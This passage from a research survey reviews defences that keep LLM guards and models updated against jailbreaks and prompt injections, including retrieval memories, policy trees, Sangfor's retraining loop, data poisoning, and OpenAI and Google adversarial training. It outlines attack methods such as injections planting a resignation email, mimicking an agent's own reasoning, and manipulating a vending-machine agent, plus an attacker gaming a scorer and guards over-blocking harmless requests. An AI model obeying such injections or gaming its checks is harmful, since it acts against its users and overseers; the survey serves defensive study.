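The same kind of stored text prevented about four fifths of the successful Skeleton Key attacks on Llama but only a quarter of those on Qwen. A developer therefore cannot assume that a pool will protect different models equally well. SCR also eliminated an attack that translates requests into Marathi, but that attack had worked only 13% of the time, and a fixed set of ordinary refusals had already cut its success rate to under 2%.

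The extra text and the search raised the total running time on MMLU from 48.9 to 81.4 seconds. Memory use roughly doubled because the embedding model was about as large as the chatbot. With a larger chatbot, the search would account for a smaller share of the time and memory. Scores on MMLU and a set of school mathematics problems barely changed, but Chen and colleagues did not measure how often SCR refused harmless requests that look like the stored attacks. They expect SCR to work less well against very new attacks that have no close match in the pool.

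*Membrane* (2026) describes a way to reduce such refusals. Each entry in the guard's memory pairs an attack with a similar harmless request, so the guard has examples of what to allow as well as what to block. When the researchers tested memory from one attack on another, the guard kept 87% to 88% of its F1 score. That is more transfer than Chen and colleagues found between ReNeLLM and Skeleton Key. But F1 also depends on how the guard treats harmless requests, so it does not show how many attacks the guard stopped.

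### Adding summaries of strategies

A pool of past attacks helps little against a new attack that uses the same method with entirely different wording. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps three stores. One holds about 2,400 jailbreak prompts, another summaries of 30 research papers on jailbreaks, and the third about 900 harmful answers. An input agent compares each user's request with the stored prompts and then, if it finds no close match, with the strategies in the summaries. An output agent compares the chatbot's answer with the stored answers. If the output agent catches an attack that the input agent missed, the system adds the prompt to the first store.

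This feedback can build a defence quickly. In one experiment, the stores started empty and the input agent learned only from attacks that the output agent caught. The input agent's detection rate rose from 0.033 to 0.800 after about 90 attack prompts, averaged over three runs on a mixture of attacks.

Detection rates varied widely around this average. They came close to 100% for four attacks built on fixed templates, after only a few examples of each. They stayed much lower for PAIR and a similar attack, TAP, whose rewritten prompts may have little wording in common. The complete system caught only 70% to 77% of PAIR attacks, depending on the target model, even when all its stores were filled and included PAIR prompts and a summary of the PAIR paper.

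The feedback also depends on the output agent, which misses most of the attacks that reach it. Chang and colleagues looked at attacks that got harmful answers from ChatGLM3-6B, one of their targets. The input agent missed 13.7% of them, and the output agent caught only 15.9% of those. The other 84% got through both agents, so the system got no feedback from them. This matters less for a template that many people use, since catching one copy is enough to recognise the rest. An attacker who writes a new prompt each time could go unnoticed for much longer.

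A system that collects jailbreaks automatically also picks up some harmless text. GuardrailAgent blocked 1.6% of 1,000 harmless prompts, compared with 0.1% for Llama Guard 4. One blocked prompt was a request for a one-day tour of Rome. It resembled an entry in a public jailbreak collection that, as Chang and colleagues quote it, is also just a request for a travel itinerary. A person checking the new entries could have removed that entry, but the system is meant to run without human help.

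The team also had another model replace words with synonyms until a prompt no longer resembled anything in the first store. This worked for 232 of 1,440 prompts, but the strategy summaries stopped most of those, and only 20 obtained a harmful answer. The success rate fell from 4.9% for the original prompts to 1.4% after the changes, perhaps because the new words spoiled the jailbreak. However, this attacker tried to avoid only one of the system's checks, and one who tried to avoid all of them at once might succeed more often.

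Each harmless request goes through both agents, which takes about 10 seconds and costs about $0.009. A service with a million such requests a day would pay around $9,000 a day for the guard. Chang and colleagues deliberately tested the guard on three old, weak chatbots to make the guard's own contribution easier to measure.

### Turning failures into written policies

*Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) begins with a test that RapidResponseBench left out, in which two adaptive attackers get a limited number of attempts at each harmful request in HarmBench. Both attackers use the defended system's replies to revise their prompts. AutoDAN-Turbo discovers and reuses its own jailbreak strategies, while X-Teaming works over several turns of conversation.

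Llama Guard 3, which did well on fixed attacks, gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash little protection against these attackers. It cut the success rate of plain harmful requests from 26% to 3% and that of a fixed set of jailbreaks from 26% to 8%, but it cut AutoDAN-Turbo's only from 98.0% to 97.9%. SafeHarbor, a guard that looks up safety rules in a stored memory, did only slightly better, so a memory that never changes is not enough.

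Their own system, Self-Evolving Defense (SED), learns from each failure in four steps:

1. After the model finishes a task, a judge reads the whole record and decides whether the model did something harmful.
2. If it did, the judge describes what went wrong.
3. A language model turns the description into a policy, which states when it applies, what signs to look for and how to respond.
4. The system files the policy in a tree, with general policies above specific ones.

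For each later request, the system finds the three most relevant policies and adds them to the model's prompt, along with the general policies above them. For example, one policy came from an attack that got the model to play a character with no rules and write false claims about an election. The policy is to reject any such character but still do the underlying task if it is harmless. The system retrieved this policy 303 times in the HarmBench test and recorded 289 of those uses as successful. The HarmBench memory contained only 12 policies, drawn from 17 failures.

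Le and colleagues then added the parts of SED one at a time, which shows how much each form of memory contributes. The table gives attack success rates against DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| Defence | AutoDAN-Turbo | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 50.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 97.9% | 39.9% |
| SafeHarbor | 93.4% | 35.2% |
| SED with stored attacks only | 42.3% | 19.7% |
| SED with policies | 28.1% | 14.0% |
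| SED with policies in a tree | 17.8% | 7.8% |

Storing past attacks accounts for most of the reduction in attack success rate. Rewriting them as policies cuts the remaining rate by about a third, and arranging the policies in a tree cuts it by roughly another 40%. A policy serves the same purpose as the summary in step 2 of rapid response. Peng and colleagues use the summary to write more training data, while SED gives the policy directly to the model.

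SED had a smaller effect on newer models because attacks on them succeeded less often to begin with. It reduced AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate from 30% to 7% on GLM-5.2 and from 19% to 10% on Kimi K3. Le and colleagues left these two models out of the comparison on fixed benchmarks because fixed attacks already failed so often against them.

In a separate run against GLM-5.2, the team stopped updating the memory after the first 100 harmful requests while X-Teaming continued to attack. X-Teaming succeeded on 23.4% of requests without a defence, 13.4% with the frozen memory and 9.4% when the memory was still being updated. A fixed set of policies thus gave most of the benefit, at least over a short run against one attacker.

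These results do not show that SED can handle new strategies, because its memory starts empty for each benchmark and learns from the same attacker it later faces. AutoDAN-Turbo varies its methods more than RapidResponseBench does, which makes it a harder test than a fixed set of variants, but the attacker did not change partway through. Le and colleagues say that SED may do worse against attacks very different from the failures it has seen, because it may lack a suitable policy or fail to retrieve one.

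The judge is another weak point. It is the same model as the one under attack, called separately, so it may repeat that model's mistakes. It also marked some legitimate test tasks as harmful when they involved suspicious-looking steps, such as paying an investigator through a hidden website, and the resulting policies then blocked similar tasks. A frozen library of 14 policies raised refusals of harmless agent tasks from zero to 5.1% and lowered the average score on those tasks from 66.9% to 64.7%. When the system went on learning from harmless tasks, the score fell further, to 63.1%.

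SED can appear to need less compute than it does. In a test with coding agents, it used fewer tokens per task than the undefended model because it refused harmful tasks early. That difference would mostly disappear in ordinary traffic, where almost every task is harmless. The comparison also leaves out the tokens used by the judge, which read all 1,424 finished tasks to find the 96 failures on which 23 policies were based.

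### When stored text is enough and when to retrain

A new policy or example stored as text takes effect with the next request, even if the developer rents the model from another company and cannot change its weights. Stored text is likely to be enough when the attacks closely resemble each other, as when people copy a template from a forum. It may also be enough when the model can recognise the harm once directed to look for it. SED probably depends on this ability, since a policy describes what to look for but the model still has to find it.

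The case for retraining is stronger when attacks share a method but little wording. The most direct evidence comes from Peng and colleagues, who gave the same guard the same variants either as training data or as retrieved examples. Retraining worked better on both the observed strategies and the unseen variants. However, the guard was a small model from 2024, and a stronger one might make better use of retrieved examples. Le and colleagues did not compare SED with a guard retrained on observed attacks, so their results do not show which would do better against an adaptive attacker.

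Heavy traffic also favours retraining. A retrieved example lengthens every request, including the harmless ones, while a retrained guard uses the same computation per request as before. If an attack is likely to stay in use for months on a busy service, training on it once will probably take less computation than including it in the prompt millions of times. A small guard may also be unable to follow a long policy that a large model would understand, in which case only changing its weights will help.

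A developer can use the two in sequence, adding a stored policy on the first day and deploying a retrained guard after generating the variants and checking the false positives. Some systems start the retraining automatically. The detector in *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), for example, triggers a small LoRA update to the guard each time it flags an input.

Automatic learning of either kind gives attackers some influence over the defence, because they supply the examples. *Rapid Poison* reports that production systems, including Anthropic's safeguards for its more capable models, already use rapid response. It also reports that attackers can corrupt the training data so that the new guard blocks harmless requests or lets jailbreaks through. Stored text is easier to repair than a guard after such an attack, because the developer can read the entries and delete the bad ones. To repair a guard, the developer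 has to go back to an earlier copy, find the bad examples among thousands of generated ones and train again.

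## How to keep updating a guard without losing earlier protection

A guard trained to block fraud requests in classical Chinese may next need training on gambling requests, and then on a new kind of role-play. Each update can undo part of an earlier one, so the guard may pass its newest test while old attacks start working again or it starts blocking harmless requests.

A guard needs updating because attacks change. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled ten months of jailbreaks and harmless requests from 2023 and trained a detector on the first month. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. They retrained a second detector every week on all the data so far, using its own predictions as labels. It caught 99.7% of jailbreaks with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 95.8% for the unchanged detector. Retraining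 on human labels did no better.

This worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly. The retrained detector caught at most 14% of the successful attacks from two automated methods missing from its training data. The researchers also simulated the timing of most of the jailbreaks, using votes on a website that collected them.

### What goes wrong over many updates

An update can make a guard block too much, especially if it contains only attacks. The F1 score reflects both this error and missed attacks. In terms of counts, it is:

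F1 = 100 × 2C / (2C + M + B)

C is the number of harmful requests the guard catches, M the number it misses and B the number of harmless requests it blocks.

*AdaptiveGuard* compares two ways of updating a guard on jailbreaks alone. On ordinary prompts, the guard scored about 85 after small LoRA updates and 80 after updates to all its weights. The test set held 640 harmful prompts and 314 harmless ones, so a guard that blocked everything would score 100 × 1,280 / 1,594, or 80.3. The guard with all its weights updated scored between 80.0 and 80.1 after each of ten attacks, so it may have learned to block nearly everything. That would also explain why it stopped every new attack.

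Training a guard on new attacks can make old ones work again, a problem known as forgetting. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained guards on five areas of harm, one after another, such as cyberattacks and unsafe actions by agents. The guards became worse at identifying the type of harm as new areas were added. The researchers' alternative, RouteGuard, trains a small new guard for each area and freezes the old ones. Only the router, which selects the guards that check a conversation, needs retraining.

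However, RouteGuard's router trained on a 20% sample from all the areas, while the single guards trained on each new area in turn. When a single guard with 8 billion weights trained on every area at once, it averaged an F1 of 70.5 across types of harm, almost the same as RouteGuard's 71.0. This suggests that the single guards lost earlier protection mainly because their training no longer included the old examples.

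Developers can detect forgetting with a regression test, which reruns every old test on each new version of the guard. *AdaptiveGuard* describes a guard that learned ten attacks in sequence, but the researchers tested it on each attack only right after the update for that attack. The near-perfect results therefore don't show whether the guard still blocked the first attack after learning the tenth.

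Sood, Gungor and Rosing (2026), in *COPA*, measure this with backward transfer:

BWT = 1/(T − 1) · Σ ( m_T,j − m_j,j )

Here m_i,j is the share of attack j that the system blocks after update i, T is the number of updates, and the sum runs over every attack except the last. Suppose an attack succeeded 80% of the time before the developer trained against it, 2% just afterwards and 40% several updates later. The share blocked has fallen from a peak of 98% to 60%, so this attack contributes −0.38 to the sum.

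Measured forgetting depends on the starting point of the comparison. *DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines forgetting as the rise in an attack's success rate since it first got through, before the model had learned from it. By that definition, the defense against the attack in the example has improved by 40 points, even though the model later lost some of the protection it had gained. Backward transfer is the better regression test, but because it is an average, a developer should also check the largest drop in protection against any single attack.

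The standard remedy is replay, which mixes old attacks into the new training data. Sood and colleagues and Yu and colleagues both use it to train the main model, but the choice of which attacks to replay is the same for a guard. Sood and colleagues replay most often the attacks that the model is least reliable at resisting. Yu and colleagues estimate how dangerous each stored attack still is with

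(1 + s) / (2 + s + f)

where s and f count the attack's recent successes and failures. Before each round, both counts shrink by 10%, so old evidence gradually loses its influence. An attack that has just succeeded for the first time scores 2/3. The system discards it only when the estimate falls below 0.45 and the counts add up to more than two, so one lucky refusal cannot remove a dangerous attack.

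In tests of successive versions, attackers from earlier rounds succeeded at most 1.88% of the time against later defenders. Attackers from the same round as the defender also succeeded only 1.56% to 3.44% of the time, so the defender was strong in general, and replay may explain only part of its resistance to earlier attackers.

### One round of Sangfor's update loop

Sangfor avoids choosing a few attacks to replay by training each new guard on everything it has retained. Its system, SESG (Self-Evolving Safety Guardrails), updates a guard with 1.7 billion weights that went into production on 30 March 2026. Ming and colleagues describe one round as follows:

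1. Staff confirm a new threat and describe it, with examples and a rule for what doesn't count. For gambling, advice on how to bet counts as harmful, but a discussion of gambling as a social problem does not.
2. Three language models generate about 4,000 conversations, half of them harmful and half harmless. For a new disguise, the system applies the disguise to plain requests from Sangfor's own pool, a form of proliferation. For a new topic, it writes harmful and harmless requests that look alike.
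3. Another program checks the labels and the make-up of the batch, and sends faulty examples back for repair.
4. The deployed guard classifies every example eight times. An example is hard if the guard is wrong at least once or if its average confidence is 0.8 or less. The system keeps all the hard examples and some of the easy ones.
5. A fresh copy of the base model trains on the examples retained from this round and all earlier ones.
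6. The system tests the new guard on the new threat and on all the earlier ones, then applies a release rule.

The pairs in step 2 stop the guard from learning that a topic is harmful in itself. For example, one harmful prompt asks which staking system is more scientific for a dice game, while a harmless one asks how banks can use data analysis to prevent illegal flows of money. If all the harmless examples were about the weather, a guard could get every label right by blocking any mention of money or odds.

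Such close pairs are also easy to mislabel, so step 3 uses separate instructions for checking each label, both based on the description that staff wrote. One set is for finding harmless examples mislabelled as harmful, such as an academic discussion of probability. The other is for finding betting advice presented as academic analysis among the examples labelled harmless. For a new disguise, the program also checks that the batch covers all ten of Sangfor's categories of harm.

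The release rule in step 6 depends on two numbers.

| F1 on the new threat | Largest F1 drop on an earlier threat | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Below 90 | Any | The system generates the data again |
| 90 or more, but below 95 | Any | Reinforcement learning repairs the guard |
| 95 or more | More than 5 points | Reinforcement learning repairs the guard |
| 95 or more | 5 points or less | The guard ships |

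In the repair stage, the guard classifies examples from all the rounds so far and receives a reward for correct labels. The penalty is larger for missing a harmful request than for blocking a harmless one. If the repaired guard still isn't good enough, the round returns to data generation, and after a second failure a person takes over.

The rule measures each drop from the version now in production, so small losses can add up. The score on an earlier threat could fall from 98 to 94, then to 90, and reach 78 after five updates, with every release within the limit. Comparing each new guard with the best score any version has achieved on that threat would prevent this. The rule also doesn't cover the guard's performance on general safety benchmarks, which Sangfor tracks separately.

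### Training on the guard's own errors

The gambling update shows how step 4 works. The test set held 357 harmful requests and 399 harmless ones. Sangfor's original guard caught 42.58% of the harmful requests (152) and blocked 17.79% of the harmless ones (71), so its F1 was 100 × 304 / (304 + 205 + 71), or 52.4. After the gambling update, the guard caught 98.88% (353) and blocked 1.50% (6), for an F1 of 98.6. Three earlier updates on other threats produced a small part of this gain, raising the gambling F1 to 60.0.

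The guard had mostly erred by letting gambling requests through, so most of the hard examples were harmful. Training on those alone could make the guard block too much. SESG therefore adds half as many easy examples as hard ones for the label the guard already handles well, and a quarter as many for the other label.

The published totals imply about 1,520 hard harmful examples and 560 hard harmless ones. Adding the 380 easy harmful examples and 280 easy harmless ones gives 2,740. Ming and colleagues compared this mixture with three others, including one that swapped the two rates.

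| Gambling examples used in training | Number | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original guard) | 0 | 42.58% | 17.79% | 52.42 |
| Hard examples only | 2,080 | 89.92% | 8.77% | 90.06 |
| Rates reversed | 2,980 | 96.64% | 8.02% | 94.00 |
| SESG's rates | 2,740 | 98.88% | 1.50% | 98.61 |
| The whole batch | 4,000 | 96.92% | 2.01% | 97.32 |

With the rates reversed, the guard blocked 32 harmless requests instead of 6, even though it had trained on more examples. It would also have missed the release threshold of 95.

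The effect was weaker for role-play, where the original guard had the opposite fault and blocked 66.87% of harmless requests. Reversing the rates there lowered F1 only from 98.44 to 97.26. Ming and colleagues also report that training on hard examples alone lowered F1 on role-play by about nine points. But their figures for harmful requests caught and harmless requests blocked give an F1 of about 93.6, not the 89.37 in their table, so the loss was closer to five points.

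Piet and colleagues found a similar effect in a different setting. At a false-positive rate of 1%, their detector caught 99.8% of jailbreaks when they retrained it each week on all the data, 98.0% when they didn't retrain it, and 97.8% when they retrained it each week on only the most uncertain half of the data. Easy examples evidently help a guard retain what it has already learned.

Training the guard on SESG's mixture worked about as well as training it on the whole batch. With the mixture, the guard caught seven more gambling requests and blocked two fewer harmless ones, and the results on role-play were nearly equal. The main benefit is a smaller training set, since SESG kept only 50% to 70% of each batch across the six updates.

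This slows the growth of the data but does not stop it. Sangfor had to handle 15 new threats in two months. At that pace, with about 2,400 examples per threat, it would add about 216,000 examples a year, more than the roughly 200,000 used to train the original guard. Each update also takes more compute than the last, because it retrains the guard from scratch on all the retained data. Piet and colleagues expect the same problem if their detector runs for several years.

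### Six updates and two months in production

Ming and colleagues report the F1 score of every version on six of the 15 threats.

| New threat, in order of update | Just before its update | Just after its update | After all six updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 72.68 | 96.65 | 96.24 |
| False claims about which country owns a territory | 24.62 | 98.98 | 99.12 |
| False claims about physical harm | 70.00 | 99.21 | 99.22 |
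| Help with gambling | 59.97 | 98.61 | 98.20 |
| Role-play | 87.33 | 98.44 | 97.87 |
| Mathematical symbols | 68.67 | 97.00 | 97.00 |

High scores just after each update are expected because the release rule requires at least 95, so the last column is more informative. Backward transfer, calculated with F1 instead of the share of attacks blocked, is −0.25 points over the first five threats. No update lowered the score on an earlier threat by more than 0.83 points, so retraining on all the retained data prevented forgetting on these tests.

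The low scores in the first column show that protection against one threat carried over poorly to the next. Repairing the guard may also have made it slightly worse at threats it had not yet trained on. In the role-play round, reinforcement learning raised the role-play score from 93.46 to 98.44 and improved the scores on all four earlier threats, but the score on mathematical symbols, a later threat, fell from 73.19 to 68.67.

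The team also tested the guard on three published attacks that resemble its new disguises, to check that it had not merely learned the habits of Sangfor's own users. The final guard's F1 scores were 94.03 for classical Chinese, 97.08 for role-play and 92.36 for symbolic logic. These test sets contain no harmless requests, so the scores do not reflect any tendency to block too much. They correspond to catching about 89%, 94% and 86% of the attacks, so a persistent attacker has a better chance of getting through than the F1 scores suggest.

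Over the six updates, the guard's detection rate on the published version of the classical Chinese attack moved between about 85% and 95%, with no clear trend. Sangfor's own test missed these changes, as the F1 score for classical Chinese on its traffic stayed between 95.2 and 96.7. A regression test that uses only familiar examples of an old attack can therefore make the protection look steadier than it is.

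General performance held up well. Between the original guard and the sixth update, F1 rose on five of six public safety benchmarks and fell by 0.24 points on the other, a collection from OpenAI. The score on that benchmark had dropped by four points in the gambling round before recovering. When Ming and colleagues repeated all six updates on three other base models, with 2 to 8 billion weights, scores on the new threats again rose to 95 or more, though a few general scores fell by up to 1.7 points.

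A normal round takes about 16 hours: 2 for staff to confirm the threat and prepare examples, 5 to generate data, 3 to check and rebalance it, and 6 to train on eight high-end chips. Reinforcement learning, which two of the six rounds needed, adds about 8 hours. The manual process took 40 to 90 hours because staff labelled data by hand and usually retrained several times. A guard updated with SESG still has to pass a release review, so users may wait longer than 24 hours for the protection.

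Between April and June 2026, SESG handled 14 of the 15 new threats without staff taking over. The manual process had handled three or four a month. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data, which Sangfor's staff dealt with after SESG failed twice. SESG failed because the models that generate its examples are weak in such languages. Any defence that depends on generated data will be weakest where those models are weak, and rare languages are already a known way around safety training.

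SESG also handles only single requests and single exchanges, so it cannot learn from a multi-turn attack like Crescendo. Ming and colleagues chose this limit because most traffic from Sangfor's customers has only one turn, but an attacker who knows about the limit has a reason to use several turns.

Sangfor took part in the study of its own product, supplied the traffic and selected the six threats that appear in the results. The other nine threats have no published scores. The team has released its nine test sets, so outsiders can check other guards on the same examples, but nobody has reported an independent test of SESG in production. The study also didn't include an adaptive attacker who searches each new guard for weaknesses. The evidence is good that a company can add protection quickly without losing what it had, but weaker on how long each new protection lasts once attackers respond.

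### Protecting the update data

*Rapid Poison*, a 2026 workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, found that attackers can also poison the data used for updates. SESG's human confirmation, data checks and rollback help protect against this.

A round starts only after staff have confirmed the threat and approved the examples. For a new disguise, the examples only define the rewriting rules. The requests come from Sangfor's own pool, so outside text has less influence on the training set. For a new topic, the models imitate the examples more directly, so human review matters more.

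Fully automatic labelling lacks this protection. If Piet and colleagues' detector misses an attack, it adds the attack to its training data as a harmless request. In one test, the detector started with only a week of human labels. After weekly retraining on its own labels, it caught 97.5% of jailbreaks at a false-positive rate of 1%, slightly fewer than the 98.0% it caught with no retraining. With human labels throughout, it caught 99.8%. These errors arose without deliberate poisoning, since the researchers assumed that attackers did not know about the detector.

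User reports can also be wrong. *LiSA* (2026) describes a system that leaves the guard's weights unchanged and turns reported failures into stored policies. The system applies a policy broadly only when enough evidence supports it, which limits the effect of a few mistaken reports.

The data checks in step 3 can catch a poisoned example if it has a wrong label or faulty format, but they are less likely to catch one designed to pass them. The regression test adds some protection because it would block the release if poisoned data weakened the guard against an earlier threat by more than 5 points. It would not detect weaker performance on requests outside the test sets.

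If a bad guard ships, Sangfor can return to the previous version. Sangfor trains each version from the base model, so once staff delete the bad round's data, new versions will carry no trace of it. This works only if staff know which examples came from which round. If they discover the problem five updates later, Sangfor will have trained all five versions on the poisoned data. Ming and colleagues report no test of these safeguards against deliberate poisoning.

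## How to retrain the model itself after release

Updating a guard leaves the model behind it unchanged, so an attack that gets past the guard works as well as it did before. In December 2025, OpenAI retrained a released model, the agent in its ChatGPT Atlas browser, and sent the new version to every user.

### The Atlas loop

In agent mode, Atlas reads pages, clicks and types in the user's own browser, so any web page or email it opens may contain a prompt injection. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company searches for these attacks and trains against them:

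1. An attacker, which is itself a language model, writes a candidate injection, such as the text of an email.
2. A simulator runs the Atlas agent on a task in which it meets the injection, and returns the agent's full reasoning and actions.
3. The attacker revises the injection and tries again, several times over, before it submits a final version. Reinforcement learning then makes the attacker more likely to repeat whatever worked.
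4. OpenAI trains an updated agent against its best attackers, giving priority to the attacks that currently succeed.
5. The new checkpoint (a saved set of weights) goes out to all users.

The record in step 2 helps the attacker more than a pass or fail would, because it shows where an attempt went wrong. OpenAI reports that the attacker learned to steer the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps, whereas most earlier automated red teaming only got a model to produce a set phrase or take a single wrong action. In the published example, an email tells the agent to send the user's boss a resignation letter. When the user later asks for an out-of-office reply, the agent finds the email while working and resigns on the user's behalf. The Decoder reports that after the update, the agent noticed the injection and asked the user what to do.

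OpenAI calls this a "rapid response loop", but the procedure that Peng and colleagues tested starts from an attack in live traffic, whereas the attacks behind the December update came from OpenAI's own red teaming of a released product. If nobody outside OpenAI had found those attacks, their exposure window was zero. OpenAI says it can also feed techniques seen in real attacks into the same loop.

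The announcement includes no success rates from before or after the update, and Tech Digest reported that a spokesperson declined to tell reporters whether the measures had measurably reduced successful injections. Even with such figures, it would be hard to attribute any improvement to the new weights alone, because OpenAI strengthened the safeguards around the agent in the same update.

### Whether the defender has the advantage

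OpenAI expects to stay ahead of outside attackers because it has access to its models' internals, understands its own defences and has more computing power. A later system, GPT-Red, gives some evidence on all three advantages. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe it in *GPT-Red* as an attacker trained with about as much compute as OpenAI used for the reinforcement learning of its recent GPT-5 models.

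Computing power clearly helps find attacks. GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of a set of scenarios from a public prompt-injection contest, compared with 13% for human red teamers, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026). But an outsider can get some of this success with GPT-5.5, which, without any special training, did about as well as the humans when it wrote a single attack and much better when it could test its attacks on the target and revise them. The contest scenarios were also fixed in advance, and Wallace and colleagues note that people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not.

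Access to the target's internals seems to matter less than one might expect. GPT-Red sends the target a limited number of queries, as an outsider would, though it often also sees the target's token probabilities and sometimes its full reasoning. One of the strongest attacks it found was an injection that imitates the agent's own reasoning, so the agent mistakes the attacker's plan for its own. Outside researchers found the same attack independently.

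An attacker also doesn't need to know the defences in detail. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description of an agent that ran a vending machine in its office, along with a simulation to practise on. Its attack then worked on the real machine, cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancelling another customer's order. An outsider would have to build the simulation, which takes effort but no secret information.

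Outside attackers need only one attack that works, can put it anywhere the agent might read, and can practise on each new checkpoint after OpenAI has finished training it. Fortune (2025) reported a warning from the browser company Brave that all AI browsers are vulnerable to such attacks, and OpenAI doubts that anyone will ever fully solve prompt injection. The defender's advantage is that it can find many attacks early, provided its simulator can represent them.

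### What the later figures show

OpenAI later published results for successive models in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The table gives the share of known injections that each model resisted. The attacks in the last column are stronger versions of those in the middle column.

| Model | Injections in connected services, such as email | Injections in search results and tool outputs |
|---|---|---|
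| GPT-5.1 | 64.9% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.1% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | Not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 91.0% |

It is uncertain how much of this came from automated attackers. OpenAI's post says they were first used in training for GPT-5.3, while Wallace and colleagues say GPT-5.2, so they may or may not have caused the largest jump in the middle column. Each model also differs from the last in many other ways.

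GPT-Red is a harder test because it adapts to its target. It succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol on 0.05% of direct attempts, in which a user tries to override the developer's instructions, and on 3.77% of indirect ones, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported an indirect rate of 0.21% for Astra, an 18-fold drop. These rates are averages over every query the attacker makes. If attempts were independent, an attacker making 100 indirect attempts would have a 98% chance of at least one success against GPT-5.6 Sol and a 19% chance against Astra. OpenAI ran the tests without the other safeguards that protect its products, so real attacks should succeed less often.

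GPT-5.6 had trained on attacks from GPT-Red, which partly explains GPT-Red's low success rate against it. Wallace and colleagues therefore kept some material out of the training: one data set from each area, all of agentic coding, and the stronger half of a collection of GPT-Red's attacks. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in these tests. These figures overstate the everyday risk, because the team had picked many of the attacks for their strength and grading errors made a perfect score impossible. Still, they are far below the 96% or more that GPT-5.6 resisted in the indirect test against GPT-Red. GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack that people wrote for the contest, but those attacks targeted older models.

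These figures show that OpenAI's models became much harder to attack while the company was running this kind of loop, but none of them measures the December update to Atlas.

### Google DeepMind's results with Gemini

Seven months before the Atlas announcement, Google DeepMind published a fuller account of a similar effort, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers attacked Gemini 2.0 and used the results to train its successor, Gemini 2.5, so users received the fix in a new model rather than as a patch to the old one.

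The team built the training data in three steps. First, they wrote varied conversations in which Gemini uses tools and the user has mentioned something private. Second, they searched for injections that made Gemini leak the private information, and had a language model expand the successful ones into thousands more. Third, to get examples of the right behaviour, they added a warning about private information to Gemini's prompt and kept only the answers in which the attack failed and Gemini did what the user had asked. Because the answers came from Gemini, training on them changed its usual style as little as possible. The team also used reinforcement learning, which did not need these example answers.

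In the test, an attacker tried to make Gemini send out a user's passport number through either an email or a calendar entry. The attacker could not see the conversation, so the same injection had to work across many conversations. The team used three attacks and optimised each against the model being tested. TAP and Actor-Critic use language models to rewrite the injection in ordinary prose, while Beam Search adds random tokens and keeps those that help the attack. The training data covered the email tool but not the calendar tool.

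| Tool and attack | ASR on Gemini 2.0 | ASR on Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Email, TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email, Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email, Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar, Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

On average, the ASR fell by 47 percentage points, from 89% to 42%. Protection against random tokens carried over fully to the calendar tool, but protection against TAP hardly did. TAP also needed no more queries to find its best injection for Gemini 2.5 than for Gemini 2.0. A highly successful attack on Gemini 2.0 had cost less than $10. The training data included attacks from all three methods, so a new method might succeed even more often.

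A fixed test would have missed most of this. The team also ran one, with 1,799 prompts that contained injections optimised against Gemini 2.0 and used five tools that were not in the training data. The injections succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time against Gemini 2.5.

In the hardest case, TAP with the calendar tool, a change to the prompt worked better than retraining. When the team added the warning about private information after the untrusted text, TAP's success rate against the old model fell from 100% to 10.8%. Retraining alone lowered it only to 94.6%, and the two together lowered it to 6.2%. However, the warning would hinder users who want Gemini to share private details with someone they trust. Shi and colleagues also suspect that the warning suits their simple test, in which the attacker needs only one wrong action, and may work less well against longer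 attacks.

The size of the retraining effect is uncertain because Gemini 2.5 was also a more capable model. The team had seen models become easier to attack as they got better at following instructions, since an injection is itself an instruction. Adversarial training may therefore have helped more than the table shows, because the new model's better instruction-following may have offset some of the gain.

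### Training the attacker and the defender together

A defender soon learns little more from an attacker whose methods stay the same. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-Red by self-play, in which attacker and defender improve against each other. In each round, the attacker may edit one tool result or a few unprotected files in the defender's task. It tests its attack, submits a final version, and gets a reward if the attack achieves its goal within the rules. The defender gets a reward for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task, so it gains nothing by refusing everything.

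Wallace and colleagues compared training against an attacker that kept learning with training against a fixed one, using direct injections and a smaller GPT-5 model as the defender. The learning attacker produced faster gains and a more robust defender, even when the fixed attacker could refine its attacks by querying the defender. Attackers trained against a single defender tended to settle on one narrow type of attack, so OpenAI trained GPT-Red against many different models. The released model, GPT-5.6, learned from attacks generated by the trained GPT-Red and took no part in the self-play.

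Attackers in such a loop also learn to exploit the scoring. In one task, the defender's instructions banned Unicode symbols. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the program counted the reply as a violation. Training on many examples like that could teach a model to refuse to reply in Chinese.

*DARWIN* applies the same idea to a guard and, unlike OpenAI's work, includes a comparison with the number of training examples held equal. Its attacker keeps a pool of strategies, adds new ones by searching public sources and combining old ones, and drops any that fail on a test model. The table shows the share of unsafe prompts that the guard caught, averaged across nine benchmarks.

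| How the training attacks were made | Unsafe prompts caught |
|---|---|
| In advance, by the final attacker with 200 strategies | 89.6% |
| Against the current guard, with a fixed pool of 200 strategies | 92.5% |
| Against the current guard, with a pool that evolves in response to it | 95.0% |

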